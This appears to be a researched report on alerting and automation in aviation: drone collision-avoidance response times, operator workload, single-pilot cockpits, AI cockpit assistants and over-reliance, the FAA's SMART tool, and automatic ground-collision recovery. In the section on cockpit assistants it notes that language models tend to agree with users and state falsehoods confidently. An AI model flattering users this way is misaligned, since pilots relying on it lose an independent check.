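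Williams and colleagues had 32 drone pilots fly a simulated fire-fighting mission, photographing hot spots while traffic passed nearby. The preventive alert was a caution for half the pilots and an advisory for the other half. In some encounters, the other aircraft then climbed or descended towards the drone, and a more serious alert followed. Pilots failed to stay well clear in 7 of 100 such encounters with the caution and 6 of 111 (5.4 per cent) with the advisory. The two groups responded to warnings about equally fast.

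Pilots with the advisory noticed the traffic later than those with the caution. They reported it late in 24 per cent of these encounters, compared with 4 per cent, and their median delay in a sample of the late reports was nearly 12 seconds. The delay did no measurable harm in this experiment because the alert that followed left enough time. It could matter more if that alert came late or not at all.

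The analysis leaves out five pilots who manoeuvred in response to the preventive alert, three with the caution and two with the advisory. That was reasonable for comparing response times, but a needless manoeuvre is one of the harms a nuisance alert can cause. The 13 losses are also too few to rule out a difference of a few percentage points in either direction. Williams and colleagues call the results preliminary, but the results do suggest that designers can make a low-value alert less intrusive without an obvious loss of safety.

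### How fast remote pilots respond with ACAS Xu

In a NASA test of an early version of ACAS Xu, 16 active-duty drone pilots took about 17 seconds to send a manoeuvre after a corrective alert, according to *ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL (June 2019)* by Monk, Keeler and colleagues (2020). Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues (2026) point out in *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* that this includes time spent talking to the air traffic controller. In the 15-pilot warning experiment, pilots who spoke to the controller first took about five seconds longer to act than those who manoeuvred first.

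The link between the drone and the ground adds to these times. A signal sent through a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres up, takes roughly a quarter of a second to get from the drone to the ground. The alert and the returning command each make this trip, so the minimum delay is about half a second, and processing can raise it to a second or more. Suppose the link takes one second in total and the drone then turns 30 degrees at three degrees per second. After a corrective alert, the response, link and turn take about 28 of the 55 seconds available. After a warning, with the 8.1-second response from the earlier experiment, they take about 19 of 25. Delays on a busy radio frequency could use up the remaining six seconds.

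Resolution advisories leave even less time. ACAS Xu can issue advisories to turn as well as to climb or descend, and the remote pilot is expected to respond within 5 seconds to the first advisory and 2.5 seconds to later ones. In a preliminary test, pilots took more than seven seconds to enter a turn. NASA therefore had the control station fill in the advised heading or altitude, so that the pilot only had to click "Send". The average response to first advisories fell to 2.9 seconds, and 97 per cent of responses met the limit. For later advisories the average was 2.7 seconds and only 70 per cent met the limit, so even a half-second link delay matters.

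A pilot who has under three seconds to approve a pre-filled command cannot check much of it. The pilots in Smith, Rorie and colleagues (2020), *UAS Pilot Assessments of Display and Alerting*, still wanted the final say. Most accepted having commands filled in automatically but questioned letting the drone carry out advisories by itself.

Compliance also depended on how often the system changed its advice. A typical turn advisory gave four or five target headings in succession. Pilots followed 88 to 98 per cent of the first headings but only 51 per cent of the updates, explaining that they were already turning that way. NASA did not announce each new heading aloud, partly because the changes were so frequent. This resembles alert fatigue within a single encounter, although the pilots still turned left or right as instructed.

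The same simulation produced a clear case of pilots trusting a display that was wrong. Pilots lost well clear nine times after corrective alerts about aircraft that were broadcasting their position. In six of those cases, the altitude bands showed a climb or descent as safe when it was not. ACAS Xu had calculated which vertical speeds were safe, but the control station converted them into altitudes without allowing for how slowly the drone climbed. The pilots could not look outside to catch the error.

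Aircraft that do not broadcast are harder to avoid because only the drone's radar can find them. The simulated radar had a range of 6.7 nautical miles. If a drone and another aircraft approach head-on at a combined 300 knots, they lose well clear when they are about 3.1 nautical miles apart, so the radar can give at most 44 seconds' notice. In the simulation, corrective alerts about these aircraft lasted 16 seconds on average before becoming resolution advisories. In 37 of 65 cases, the pilot had not manoeuvred by then. Pilots lost well clear after 35 per cent of the corrective alerts about these aircraft, compared with 5 per cent of those about broadcasting aircraft. In Santiago and Mueller's 2015 study of 21 drone pilots and eight displays, pilots did nearly equally well against both kinds of aircraft once they had the same amount of warning.

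### Would a recommended route work better than bands?

ACAS Xu has no information about either aircraft's intended route. If a pilot turns just far enough to clear the bands, they may disappear, then return when the pilot turns back towards the planned route. Stroeve and colleagues describe simulations in which a drone went back and forth like this without reaching its destination.

Nine professional remote pilots watched videos of ACAS Xu's bands and of an alternative that draws a complete route around the other aircraft. Eight preferred the route, and one had no preference. The pilots also rated it higher for trust. But they only watched recordings, the videos assumed a pilot who always turned to the nearest edge of the bands, and some of the researchers work at the institute that developed the route system. The route system also needs both aircraft to share their planned routes, which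 many small aircraft could not do today.

A system that recommends a route also takes over the choice of action, and the experiments on degrees of automation suggested that failures do more harm at that step. The videos did not include a bad route, so they cannot show whether pilots would notice one.

Better displays can also put remote pilots at odds with air traffic control. In simulations around Rotterdam airport, Bleakley and Sunil found that remote pilots sometimes identified a traffic conflict before the controller did. If both start to solve it separately, their solutions may clash, as the controller's instruction and the TCAS II advisory did at Überlingen. Bleakley and Sunil call for procedures that let the pilot and controller agree quickly.

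### One operator with several aircraft

A short calculation shows how alerts limit the number of aircraft one person can supervise:

share of time busy = aircraft × alerts per aircraft per hour × handling time in hours

If each drone produces four alerts an hour and each alert takes 90 seconds to read, check and resolve, one drone occupies the operator for six minutes an hour, or 10 per cent of the time. Ten drones would take up the whole hour.

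The real limit is lower because alerts do not arrive one after another at convenient intervals. If they arrive at random and the operator deals with them in order, the average wait before the operator starts on an alert is

average wait = busy share × handling time ÷ [2 × (1 − busy share)]

| Aircraft | Share of time busy | Alerts that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 11 seconds |
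| 5 | 50% | 50% | 45 seconds |
| 7 | 70% | 70% | 105 seconds |
| 9 | 90% | 90% | Nearly 7 minutes |

With five drones, the operator is free half the time, but alerts would wait on average for most of the 55 seconds that a corrective alert allows. Handling urgent alerts first would help, provided that few of them are needless. Cutting needless alerts reduces the average wait proportionally more than it reduces workload. If each of seven drones gave two alerts an hour instead of four, the time the operator is busy would halve to 35 per cent, while the average wait would fall by more than three-quarters, from 105 seconds to 24.

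The calculation also assumes that alerts are independent. A thunderstorm or a satellite navigation failure could affect all seven drones at once, and the last one would wait nine minutes.

Experiments support keeping operators less than fully busy. In 2007, Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to new targets. Performance and situational awareness were clearly worse with 16. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance starts to suffer once an operator is busy about 70 per cent of the time. That may be a fair rule for planning tasks, but in the example above it would allow seven drones with a wait of 105 seconds, which is far too long for collision alerts.

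Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added waiting time to a model of how many drones one person could control, which cut the estimates by up to 67 per cent. The largest delay came from operators not realising that a drone needed them, and it remained a problem even when the drones were highly automated and needed help only occasionally. A good alert should reduce that delay, as long as the operator still responds to it promptly.

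Reliable alerts seem to help pilots fly more than one aircraft. Dixon, Wickens and Chang found in 2005 that an alert sound or an autopilot reduced the interference between tasks for 36 pilots flying one or two simulated drones. But the study did not measure how often an operator misses a collision alert as a civil drone fleet grows, for example from five to twenty. A regulator would need that figure to set a safe number of drones per operator.

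### What US and European rules allow

The main US rule for small drones bars a person from flying more than one at a time without a waiver. The FAA has proposed a new rule, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the final version was still under White House review on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline.

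Under its proposal, the FAA would judge plans to fly several drones case by case rather than set one ratio of drones to people, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. Operators with small fleets and lower-risk flights would need a permit, and those with larger or riskier operations a certificate. Each company would appoint an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators to oversee flights. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* adds that coordinators would be required only "as needed", and that neither role would require a pilot certificate. The detect-and-avoid experiments used trained pilots, most with thousands of flying hours, so their response times may be a poor guide to how these coordinators would perform.

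The proposal would also change who has to give way. In some airspace, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to yield to a drone, except around airports and over the most crowded areas. According to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, a drone would have to detect every nearby aircraft only in the highest-risk operations. In other operations, the pilot of a light aircraft might have to avoid a small drone that is very hard to see, while the drone's operator gets no alert about the light aircraft. The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January. Ryan notes that a later report by the US Government Accountability Office found gaps in the FAA's planning for preventing collisions between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

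In the European Union, flights beyond the pilot's sight generally need authorisation from a national authority, based on a risk assessment. An operator that wants one pilot to supervise several drones must justify this in its application. Both systems therefore leave the number of drones per pilot to individual approvals. This suits the limited evidence, but it makes the way each applicant estimates its alert load important.

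### One pilot in an airliner cockpit

Long airline flights carry three or four pilots so that some can rest while two stay in the cockpit. Under a proposal called extended minimum-crew operations, these flights would carry only two pilots, and one would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. Both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. Single-pilot operations put only one pilot on board.

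Airbus has studied single-pilot cruise for the A350, and Dassault designed its Falcon 10X business jet with it in mind. Supporters argue that cruise is quiet and highly automated, that a planned rest leaves pilots fresher for landing, and that airlines could fly long routes with fewer pilots. European rules already let one pilot nap briefly in the seat while the other flies, so a cockpit with one alert pilot is not entirely new.

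Pilots' unions, including the European Cockpit Association and the US Air Line Pilots Association, oppose the change. They argue that its main purpose is to save money, and that a second pilot shares the work in an emergency and catches errors that the first one misses. Unions want to protect jobs and manufacturers want to sell aircraft, but the safety argument doesn't depend on either motive.

A study published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2025 concluded that, with current cockpit designs, single-pilot cruise could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots. The problems included a pilot falling ill or asleep, the loss of cross-checking, grogginess in a pilot who has just woken, and toilet breaks. This does not show that single-pilot cruise is dangerous, but the lack of proof is enough for a regulator that requires equivalent safety to withhold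 approval.

A Lufthansa flight to Seville in February 2024 shows why pilot illness worried the researchers. The first officer of the Airbus A321 lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet. The aircraft flew on autopilot for about ten minutes with nobody in control, until the first officer recovered enough to open the door for the captain. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to an alert, so a single-pilot cockpit would need equipment that detects when the pilot is incapacitated and summons the other pilot.

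Such a monitor would have a base-rate problem. Suppose a lone pilot becomes incapacitated once in 100,000 hours, and the monitor raises a false alert once in 1,000 hours (both figures are invented). The monitor would wake the resting pilot unnecessarily about 100 times for each real incapacitation.

Even a correct alert may bring the second pilot back too late. On Air France Flight 447, the captain was resting when the autopilot disconnected. He returned about a minute and a half later, when the aircraft was already in a deep stall, and it hit the sea less than three minutes later. Two other pilots were in the cockpit throughout, so the accident also shows that having a second pilot there does not guarantee recovery.

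In a 2017 simulator study by NASA and the FAA, Bailey, Kramer and colleagues reported that airline pilots flying alone had a much higher workload than two-pilot crews and rated safety lower when equipment failed. Crews of every size still managed to overcome the failures. The study used cockpits built for two people, so a cockpit designed for one might reduce the extra workload. It would also have to replace the second pilot's checks, including checks on the automation itself.

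EASA has since turned to studying whether "smart" cockpits could first make two-pilot flights safer. US rules still require at least two pilots on every airline flight.

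## Do AI assistants in the cockpit help, or do they deepen over-reliance?

AI assistants can help pilots, but they can also deepen over-reliance. In a test with professional pilots, an aid that recommended diversion airports helped them decide faster after an engine failure. However, six of the eight pilots shown a recommendation with a hidden flaw accepted it without considering what it left out. Later tests of other assistants measured usefulness, performance or satisfaction, not over-reliance.

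### What developers have built

When pilots cannot land at their planned destination, they have to combine weather, runway, fuel and company information from several tools to choose another airport. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) built a tablet aid, described in *Beyond Recommendations*, that puts this information in one table and can recommend up to three airports. It uses a hand-tuned scoring formula rather than machine learning, but the formula has so many criteria that a pilot would struggle to work out why one airport ranked above another.

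Language models can advise on a wider range of problems. *LeRAAT* (2025) describes a flight simulator tool that gives a language model live flight data, weather and aircraft manuals. Professional pilots did an initial evaluation of it. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) describes a guide that adapts its text, sound and visual cues to the pilot's mental state. In virtual reality, eight pilots worked with this guide, with randomly chosen cues, and with little guidance beyond a checklist.

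In *Principles for ‘intelligent assistant’ systems in future flight deck design*, Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026) had four professional pilots assess an assistant that acts as well as advises. When one pilot is incapacitated, it carries out an engine shutdown checklist, with a countdown before each action so that the remaining pilot can stop it. The pilots considered switching off an engine too serious to leave to the system alone. They also disliked its spoken commentary, mainly because it could mask more important sounds.

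Saunders and colleagues also describe two assistants from HAIKU, a European research project. One directs a startled lone pilot to the most relevant instruments, and the other helps crews choose a new route around severe weather or a closed airport.

All these cockpit assistants are research prototypes. Air traffic management has adopted AI faster, and in November 2026 the FAA extended an AI planning tool called SMART to all 22 of its en route centres.

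### Why an assistant's mistakes are harder to anticipate

A crew can learn in advance where a rule-based alert is weak. For example, TCAS II gives no resolution advisories close to the ground, and it gives unnecessary ones when a fast-climbing aircraft is about to level off. There is no such list of known weaknesses for a language model, and it may answer the same question differently each time.

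*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested language-model agents on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, using the aircraft's handbook. Across repeated runs, the agents sometimes left out steps, and they made errors when their general knowledge of flying conflicted with the aircraft's procedure. A pilot could easily miss the second kind of error, because the advice might be correct for a different aircraft. The test involved no pilots, so it doesn't show whether a crew would notice these errors.

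Better models should make fewer mistakes, but pilots would then have less practice at catching them. In the gauge-monitoring experiment, people using automation with constant reliability caught only a third of its failures.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) points out that language models present false statements as fluently and confidently as true ones, and cannot reliably express uncertainty. They also tend to agree with the user, so a pilot who suspects the left engine and asks an assistant to confirm it may get agreement instead of an independent check. An answer can be only partly right, with a correct diagnosis followed by a procedure that is missing a step.

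An assistant could still help where ordinary alerts have failed. The crew of Air France Flight 447 received many failure messages, and an assistant that used them to identify unreliable airspeed readings might have saved the crew time. But if its diagnosis had been wrong, they would have had very little time to discover the error.

### What pilots did with a flawed recommendation

Zhang and colleagues recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines and gave each one of four versions of the diversion aid:

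- a plain table of airports, with no AI support
- recommendations, which appeared only after an emergency began
- hints, which marked possible problems at each airport in yellow or red, including during normal flight
- both hints and recommendations

Each pilot handled three situations in a simulator. In the one with the hidden flaw, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The aid recommended nearby Hanover, but its data did not include traffic. Other flights to Hamburg would also divert to Hanover, and in the real event behind the scenario, Hanover ran out of room. The researchers had told the pilots that the aid used only the information shown in its table.

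| | No AI | Recommendations | Hints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Rejected Hanover because of traffic | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Time saved after an engine failure, compared with no AI | – | 85 s | 99 s | 119 s |

The difference between recommendations and no AI in the first row is large and unlikely to be due to chance, but it probably overstates how much the recommendations changed pilots' thinking. Two of the seven pilots who avoided Hanover without AI did so because Berlin was closer, not because they had thought of the traffic. The second row counts only the pilots who thought of the traffic. There were five without AI and two with recommendations, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

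The evidence that hints are safer than recommendations is weaker still. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) cites the experiment as showing less over-reliance with hints, but the difference was only two pilots. If hints and recommendations were equally risky, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 30% of the time.

The hints could also mislead pilots. They marked slightly wet runways at Berlin and some other airports in red. Pilots with the plain table barely mentioned the wet runways. But many who saw the red marks found them hard to ignore, even though they thought the runways were safe. One said the red had made him look more towards Hanover.

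The time savings depended on the situation. After the engine failure, pilots decided faster with all three AI versions than with the plain table, although the result for recommendations alone was statistically weaker. In a medical emergency over the sea, recommendations alone did not clearly save time, because pilots had to check them first. Pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone. Many of them had already planned for Casablanca during normal flight, and the aid then confirmed their plan. After the Hamburg closure, when nobody was in a hurry, decisions took about equally long across the versions.

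The experiment timed decisions but did not measure workload, and only one of its three situations tested whether pilots would accept flawed advice. Each pilot also decided alone, whereas an airline captain would normally discuss a diversion with the first officer, who might have mentioned the traffic.

### What a test of over-reliance has to measure

Over-reliance is a behavior, so asking people how much they trust an assistant cannot measure it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much research still uses a general trust rating, although calibration depends on how trust compares with what the system can do. The students in Skitka's experiment, for example, underrated their aid but still followed most of its wrong advice.

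A test in which the advice is always right can't detect over-reliance, because a pilot who accepts everything without checking will get a perfect score. The small 2025 and 2026 experiments do not fill this gap. *AdaptiveCoPilot* compared ways of presenting guidance. Saunders and colleagues collected satisfaction scores and interviews, and they call for further research on reliance.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) argues that a good test must also distinguish resisting bad advice from rejecting all advice. Signal detection theory can do this by treating correct advice as the signal and acceptance as the response. The pilots in this table are invented.

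| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Ability to tell them apart (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | 95% | 75% | 1.0 |
| Pilot B | 20% | 15% | 0.2 |
| Pilot C | 95% | 15% | 2.7 |

Pilot B rejects wrong advice as often as Pilot C does, but only by rejecting nearly all advice, and so gets little benefit from the assistant. The two pilots would score the same in a study that measured only how often pilots accept wrong advice.

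A test of over-reliance needs enough wrong advice to measure how often people follow it, but not so much that they give up on the aid. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of trauma care, gave each participant nine correct recommendations and three incorrect ones. An assistant fit for airline use would be wrong far less often than one time in four, so people in such a study may be more suspicious than a crew who have had good advice for years.

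One way to detect both over-reliance and under-reliance is to record people's answers before and after they see advice. A person who drops a right answer for wrong advice has relied on it too much, and one who keeps a wrong answer despite right advice has relied on it too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this method with US Military Academy cadets and members of the public, who identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail and were sometimes given wrong advice. This was a survey exercise and not a flying task, so it is more useful to aviation as a method than as a guide to how pilots would behave in an emergency.

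### Do explanations, confidence scores or deciding first help?

Evidence from other fields suggests that explanations can make over-reliance worse. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites research in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without judging its content. It also describes a neuroradiology study in which fluent explanations from a language model led people to defer to wrong recommendations. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas, 2026) reports mixed results for attempts to reduce over-reliance.

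The diversion experiment offers limited evidence from aviation. The aid displayed its criteria and marked any that an airport failed, yet most pilots who received recommendations still accepted Hanover. Every version that gave recommendations included these explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether they helped or did harm. Seventeen pilots asked what the aid took into account, for example whether its fuel figure included reserves, while only three asked why it recommended a particular airport. A "traffic not included" note beside Hanover would have answered the more common question and pointed to the flaw.

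People also learn a tool's limits by using it. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), an observational study of UK air traffic controllers, found that controllers keep refining their sense of when to trust their tools as they work. It concludes that they will need training in the strengths and weaknesses of AI tools. Pilots would have less chance to learn the limits of an assistant that appears only in emergencies, which is an argument for letting them use it on ordinary flights.

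In the research outside aviation that Zhang and colleagues review, displaying an aid's confidence looks more promising than explaining its advice, but only if the confidence figures are accurate. Advice marked "90 per cent" should be right nine times in ten, and language models do not yet meet that standard reliably. Even an accurate score might not have helped at Hanover, because the airport did well on every criterion the aid used and the displayed confidence would probably have been high.

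Asking people to decide before they see an AI's advice has reduced over-reliance in other fields. Participants tend to dislike this approach, and they get no help with their first decision. A study of face matching, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, calls the evidence preliminary.

In the diversion experiment, three of the eight pilots who received recommendations ignored them at first and worked out their own options. Two of those three were the only pilots in the group to reject Hanover because of traffic. Nobody had assigned the three to decide first, so they may have been more careful than the others to begin with.

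Airline crews already have a similar habit. One participant said that a captain should hold back an opinion until the first officer has spoken, because otherwise the first officer will probably just agree. The same practice with an assistant would do little harm when a crew have an hour to choose an airport, but it suits an engine fire or a stall much less well.

### What European and US regulators ask for

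EASA, the European aviation regulator, sorts AI systems into three levels by how work and authority are divided between the system and the person.

| EASA level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistance | Presents information or supports a decision that the person makes | The diversion aid |
| 2. Human–AI teaming | Carries out some tasks alongside a person, who can step in | The engine shutdown assistant |
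| 3. Advanced automation | Decides and acts with little or no human supervision | An AI system that lands the aircraft when nobody can fly it |

The examples are illustrations, not EASA's own classifications. EASA divides Level 1 into presenting information and helping to choose an action. Level 2 covers cooperation, where tasks are divided in advance, and collaboration, where the person and the system can change the division as they go.

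These levels are a poor guide to the risk of over-reliance. The pilots who accepted Hanover had full authority over the decision and were using a Level 1 aid. The experiments on degrees of automation also suggested that failures do more harm once a system starts choosing the action. A system can start doing so while still at Level 1.

In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, covering machine-learning systems at Levels 1 and 2. The specifications are meant to bring the requirements of the EU's AI Act into aviation rules, because the Act does not apply directly to certified aircraft equipment. Under the Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

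Awareness is the weakest of these safeguards. The pilots in the diversion experiment knew that the aid did not account for anything outside its table, yet most of those who received recommendations still overlooked the traffic. A manufacturer could meet the requirement more convincingly by giving pilots some wrong advice in a simulator and measuring how often they caught it.

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA plans to work within existing certification methods where possible and to start with lower-risk uses. It also treats systems that stop learning before they enter service differently from those that keep learning in use, because test results for a system that keeps learning may not describe it a year later. The FAA warns against describing AI as if it were a person, whereas EASA describes people and AI as teams. This wording could affect reliance if crews who think of an assistant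 as a colleague expect it to alert them to anything important.

### The dispute over SMART

The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* argues that airlines and the agency now plan with different data, so conflicts between their plans may not appear until flights are at the gate, taxiing or in the air. The SMART system predicts congestion from about 200 data streams, including weather, traffic and controller staffing.

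A SMART recommendation passes through several people before it can affect an aircraft. In *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, Ryan (2026) explains that specialists in Washington analyse the output and send recommendations to the FAA's national command centre. The centre passes them to individual facilities, where managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

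The FAA began using SMART, an AI-based air traffic control system, around Washington on 21 September 2026. The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said it had no part in the design, testing or implementation (Daleo, 2026, *FAA’s Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union*). Twenty-five Democratic lawmakers asked the agency in October to pause the system (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Must Pause Use of AI-Based SMART ATC System, Lawmakers Say*).

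In a letter, lawmakers complained that they had seen no safety evaluation and that some staff had only days' notice or none (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). The letter cites *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* on the danger of over-relying on recommendations, especially when people are overworked. The lawmakers asked whether controllers could override a recommendation after local managers had accepted it, and whether the FAA had followed federal rules that require testing, independent review and operator training for high-impact AI.

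The FAA extended its AI tool SMART nationwide on 10 November. Two weeks later, two dozen House Democrats called it "largely untested", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. They understood the extension to have come 50 days into a 90-day evaluation. Their letter also cited the nationwide grounding of flights on 13 November, although a telecommunications fault caused the grounding. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and stressed that controllers remain in charge.

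Duffy's point is partly persuasive, because SMART does not direct aircraft in flight, and a poor recommendation would usually cause a delay before it caused any danger. But several layers of approval protect less if each person assumes the previous one checked the recommendation.

The FAA's published results measure efficiency, and they do not settle whether SMART helps or deepens over-reliance. According to Ryan, the agency says SMART contributed to 180 reroutes, which saved an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight. Even if none of those reroutes had caused a safety problem, the true rate of such problems could still be as high as about 1 in 60. The lawmakers also asked whether the FAA records which recommendations facilities accept and which they override. The agency could measure over-reliance directly if it had that record and a later judgement of which recommendations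 were sound.

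## When should the aircraft act by itself instead of alerting?

An aircraft should act by itself when a pilot could not, or often would not, respond to an alert in time, and when an unneeded action would do little harm. Fighter jets that pull themselves out of dives fit this description well. The case is weaker for an airliner that flies part of every take-off, because pilots already do that in time.

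### When an alert comes too late

An alert can save an aircraft only if the system can detect the hazard, the pilot can respond and the aircraft can complete the escape manoeuvre in the time left. Airliners approaching high ground usually have enough time. Their terrain warning systems give a first alert about 45 seconds ahead. NBAA (2026), the US business aviation association, credits the technology with a 98 per cent fall in airline crashes into terrain over two decades, though better navigation and training probably helped too.

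A diving fighter has far less time. Suppose one is descending at 30 degrees and 500 knots and loses 422 feet every second. To recover, it has to roll upright and pull up at 5 g, with the wings lifting five times the aircraft's weight. The times in this table are invented.

| | Automatic recovery | Alert to the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the danger | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Pilot's response | None | 5 s |
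| Rolling upright | 1 s | 1 s |
| Height lost before the pull-up | 630 ft | 2,740 ft |
| Height lost during the pull-up | 730 ft | 730 ft |
| Lowest height at which the system can step in | 1,360 ft | 3,470 ft |

Below 3,470 feet an alert is too late for this pilot, but automatic recovery still works down to 1,360 feet. Setting the alert to sound higher up would cause many nuisance alerts, because fighter pilots dive through these heights on purpose when they practise attacks. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which pilots soon tuned out such warnings or switched the system off. Automatic recovery doesn't have to allow for the pilot's reaction time, so it can wait until few harmless dives would be mistaken for dangerous ones. It can therefore reduce both missed dangers and needless activations, which moving an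 alert threshold cannot do.

A pilot may be unable to respond to an alert. In 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the jet went into a steep dive. The instructor, in another aircraft, repeatedly radioed the student to recover. The F-16's automatic system began the recovery before the student regained consciousness.

Conscious pilots may also fail to respond, as with the US crews who followed only 56 per cent of TCAS II advisories to climb or descend. An alert may have enough time to work in those cases, so better training or better alerts could be alternatives to automation.

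### Automatic recovery in fighter jets

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, saved the student. The US Air Force introduced it on F-16s in 2014, after more than 30 years of development.

Throughout a flight, Auto GCAS scans a stored terrain map around the aircraft's path and builds a profile of the highest ground ahead. It also calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at that moment. When that path comes within a set margin of the terrain, the system flies the recovery, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear. The pilot doesn't have to do anything but can override the system, according to Defence Blog.

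The designers worked to three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede, and avoid collision. "Do no harm" means the system must not create a danger, for example by pulling up because of faulty data. "Do not impede" means it must not interfere with the flying a fighter pilot is supposed to do. Collision avoidance comes third because pilots might have switched off a system they found intrusive. To keep needless activations very rare, the designers accepted that the system would fail to prevent some collisions.

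AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, once put the total at 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* gives a higher count of 12 F-16s and three F-22s, which implies at least 15 pilots, and the total may have risen since. One of the F-22 pilots had become disoriented over Alaska in June 2020 and lost control.

These counts are more convincing than a count of "successful" collision advisories would be, because an advisory comes early enough that the aircraft might well have missed each other anyway, whereas Auto GCAS acts when a crash is very close. A few of the pilots might still have saved themselves with a later, harder pull-up. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the US Navy would begin fitting Auto GCAS to two of its aircraft types.

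### How pilots came to trust it

Pilots at first met Auto GCAS with "fierce resistance", according to 2017 Air Force slides in ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021). Their resistance is understandable, because a pilot can ignore a false alert, but a needless pull-up takes control from the pilot, possibly in close formation or during an attack.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, by researchers from the Air Force, NASA and a California university, found that winning test pilots' trust depended on an algorithm free of nuisance activations, recoveries that resembled what a pilot would do, and training that let pilots verify the system's reliability. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) attributed much of the system's success to how closely the engineers and test pilots agreed about what it should do.

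Test pilots help shape a system, so they may trust it more readily than other pilots do. Researchers therefore ran a follow-up study at operational F-16 bases, including Hill in Utah and Aviano in Italy (Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*). In the first-year results, which Ho and colleagues published in 2017, pilots generally trusted Auto GCAS, partly because they had heard about crashes it had prevented, though they kept a healthy scepticism. When it malfunctioned, they tended to blame hardware. This suggests that an occasional fault does limited damage to trust when pilots can explain it.

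From the interviews, Ho and colleagues also identified a possible new risk. The cue on the pilot's display that shows an automatic recovery is approaching could change how pilots fly. For example, a pilot might use it to judge how much lower it is safe to go, and so depend on the system in ordinary flying.

This research explains pilots' attitudes better than it measures the effect of nuisance activations, because no group of pilots flew a more intrusive version of Auto GCAS for comparison. Mark Skoog of NASA, who co-wrote *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* with Koltai, Ho and colleagues, had also helped develop the system. Still, the pilots' emphasis on nuisance activations matches the designers' priorities and the earlier evidence that pilots switch off intrusive warnings.

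### The same idea in a light aircraft

Hook and colleagues tested a NASA ground-collision system adapted for small aircraft. They estimated that it could prevent about a quarter of fatal accidents in US general aviation. A Cessna 172 climbs slowly and may not be able to clear a ridge, so this version considers three escapes: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. It acts only when the last workable escape is about to become impossible.

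The system prevented a crash in 98.45 per cent of more than 60,000 simulated emergencies. Many of the failures happened in steep mountains at speeds close to a stall, where any recovery is difficult.

The system did much worse on ordinary flights. Hook and colleagues ran it on recorded tracks of 8,241 Cessna 172 flights from early 2021, and in 34 per cent of them it would have taken over at least once. It would have activated 6,757 times in 3,377 flight hours, or about twice an hour. Some of these activations came from errors in the recorded positions and heights, and a few were justified, so the true nuisance rate would be somewhat lower.

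Most activations occurred near airports, especially when pilots were practising repeated landings. Inhibiting the system over the runways cut one month's activations from 3,482 to 1,819, but aircraft lining up to land were often just outside the inhibited area. A sudden pull-up or turn there could itself cause an accident.

Most of the simulated recoveries also cleared the ground by a comfortable distance, so the system could probably wait longer before acting. That would reduce needless activations but provide somewhat less protection. A Cessna can never wait as long as a fighter, however, because it has much less power to climb.

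### Letting the autopilot fly a TCAS II advisory

On some Airbus airliners, the autopilot can fly a resolution advisory while the crew watch, ready to disconnect it. This removes much of the delay that TCAS II allows for. In the earlier head-on example, an autopilot that reacted after one second instead of five would add about 100 feet of vertical separation.

Automation should also improve compliance, particularly with advisories to climb or descend, which European pilots followed least well. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because a radar track shows how an aircraft moved but not whether a pilot or an autopilot was flying it. Labour groups responded to the European findings by asking for more training, according to Air Freight News' *Pilots mishandle mid-air crash warnings, European report finds*. Training could also help, but unlike automation, it would not remove the pilot's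 reaction time.

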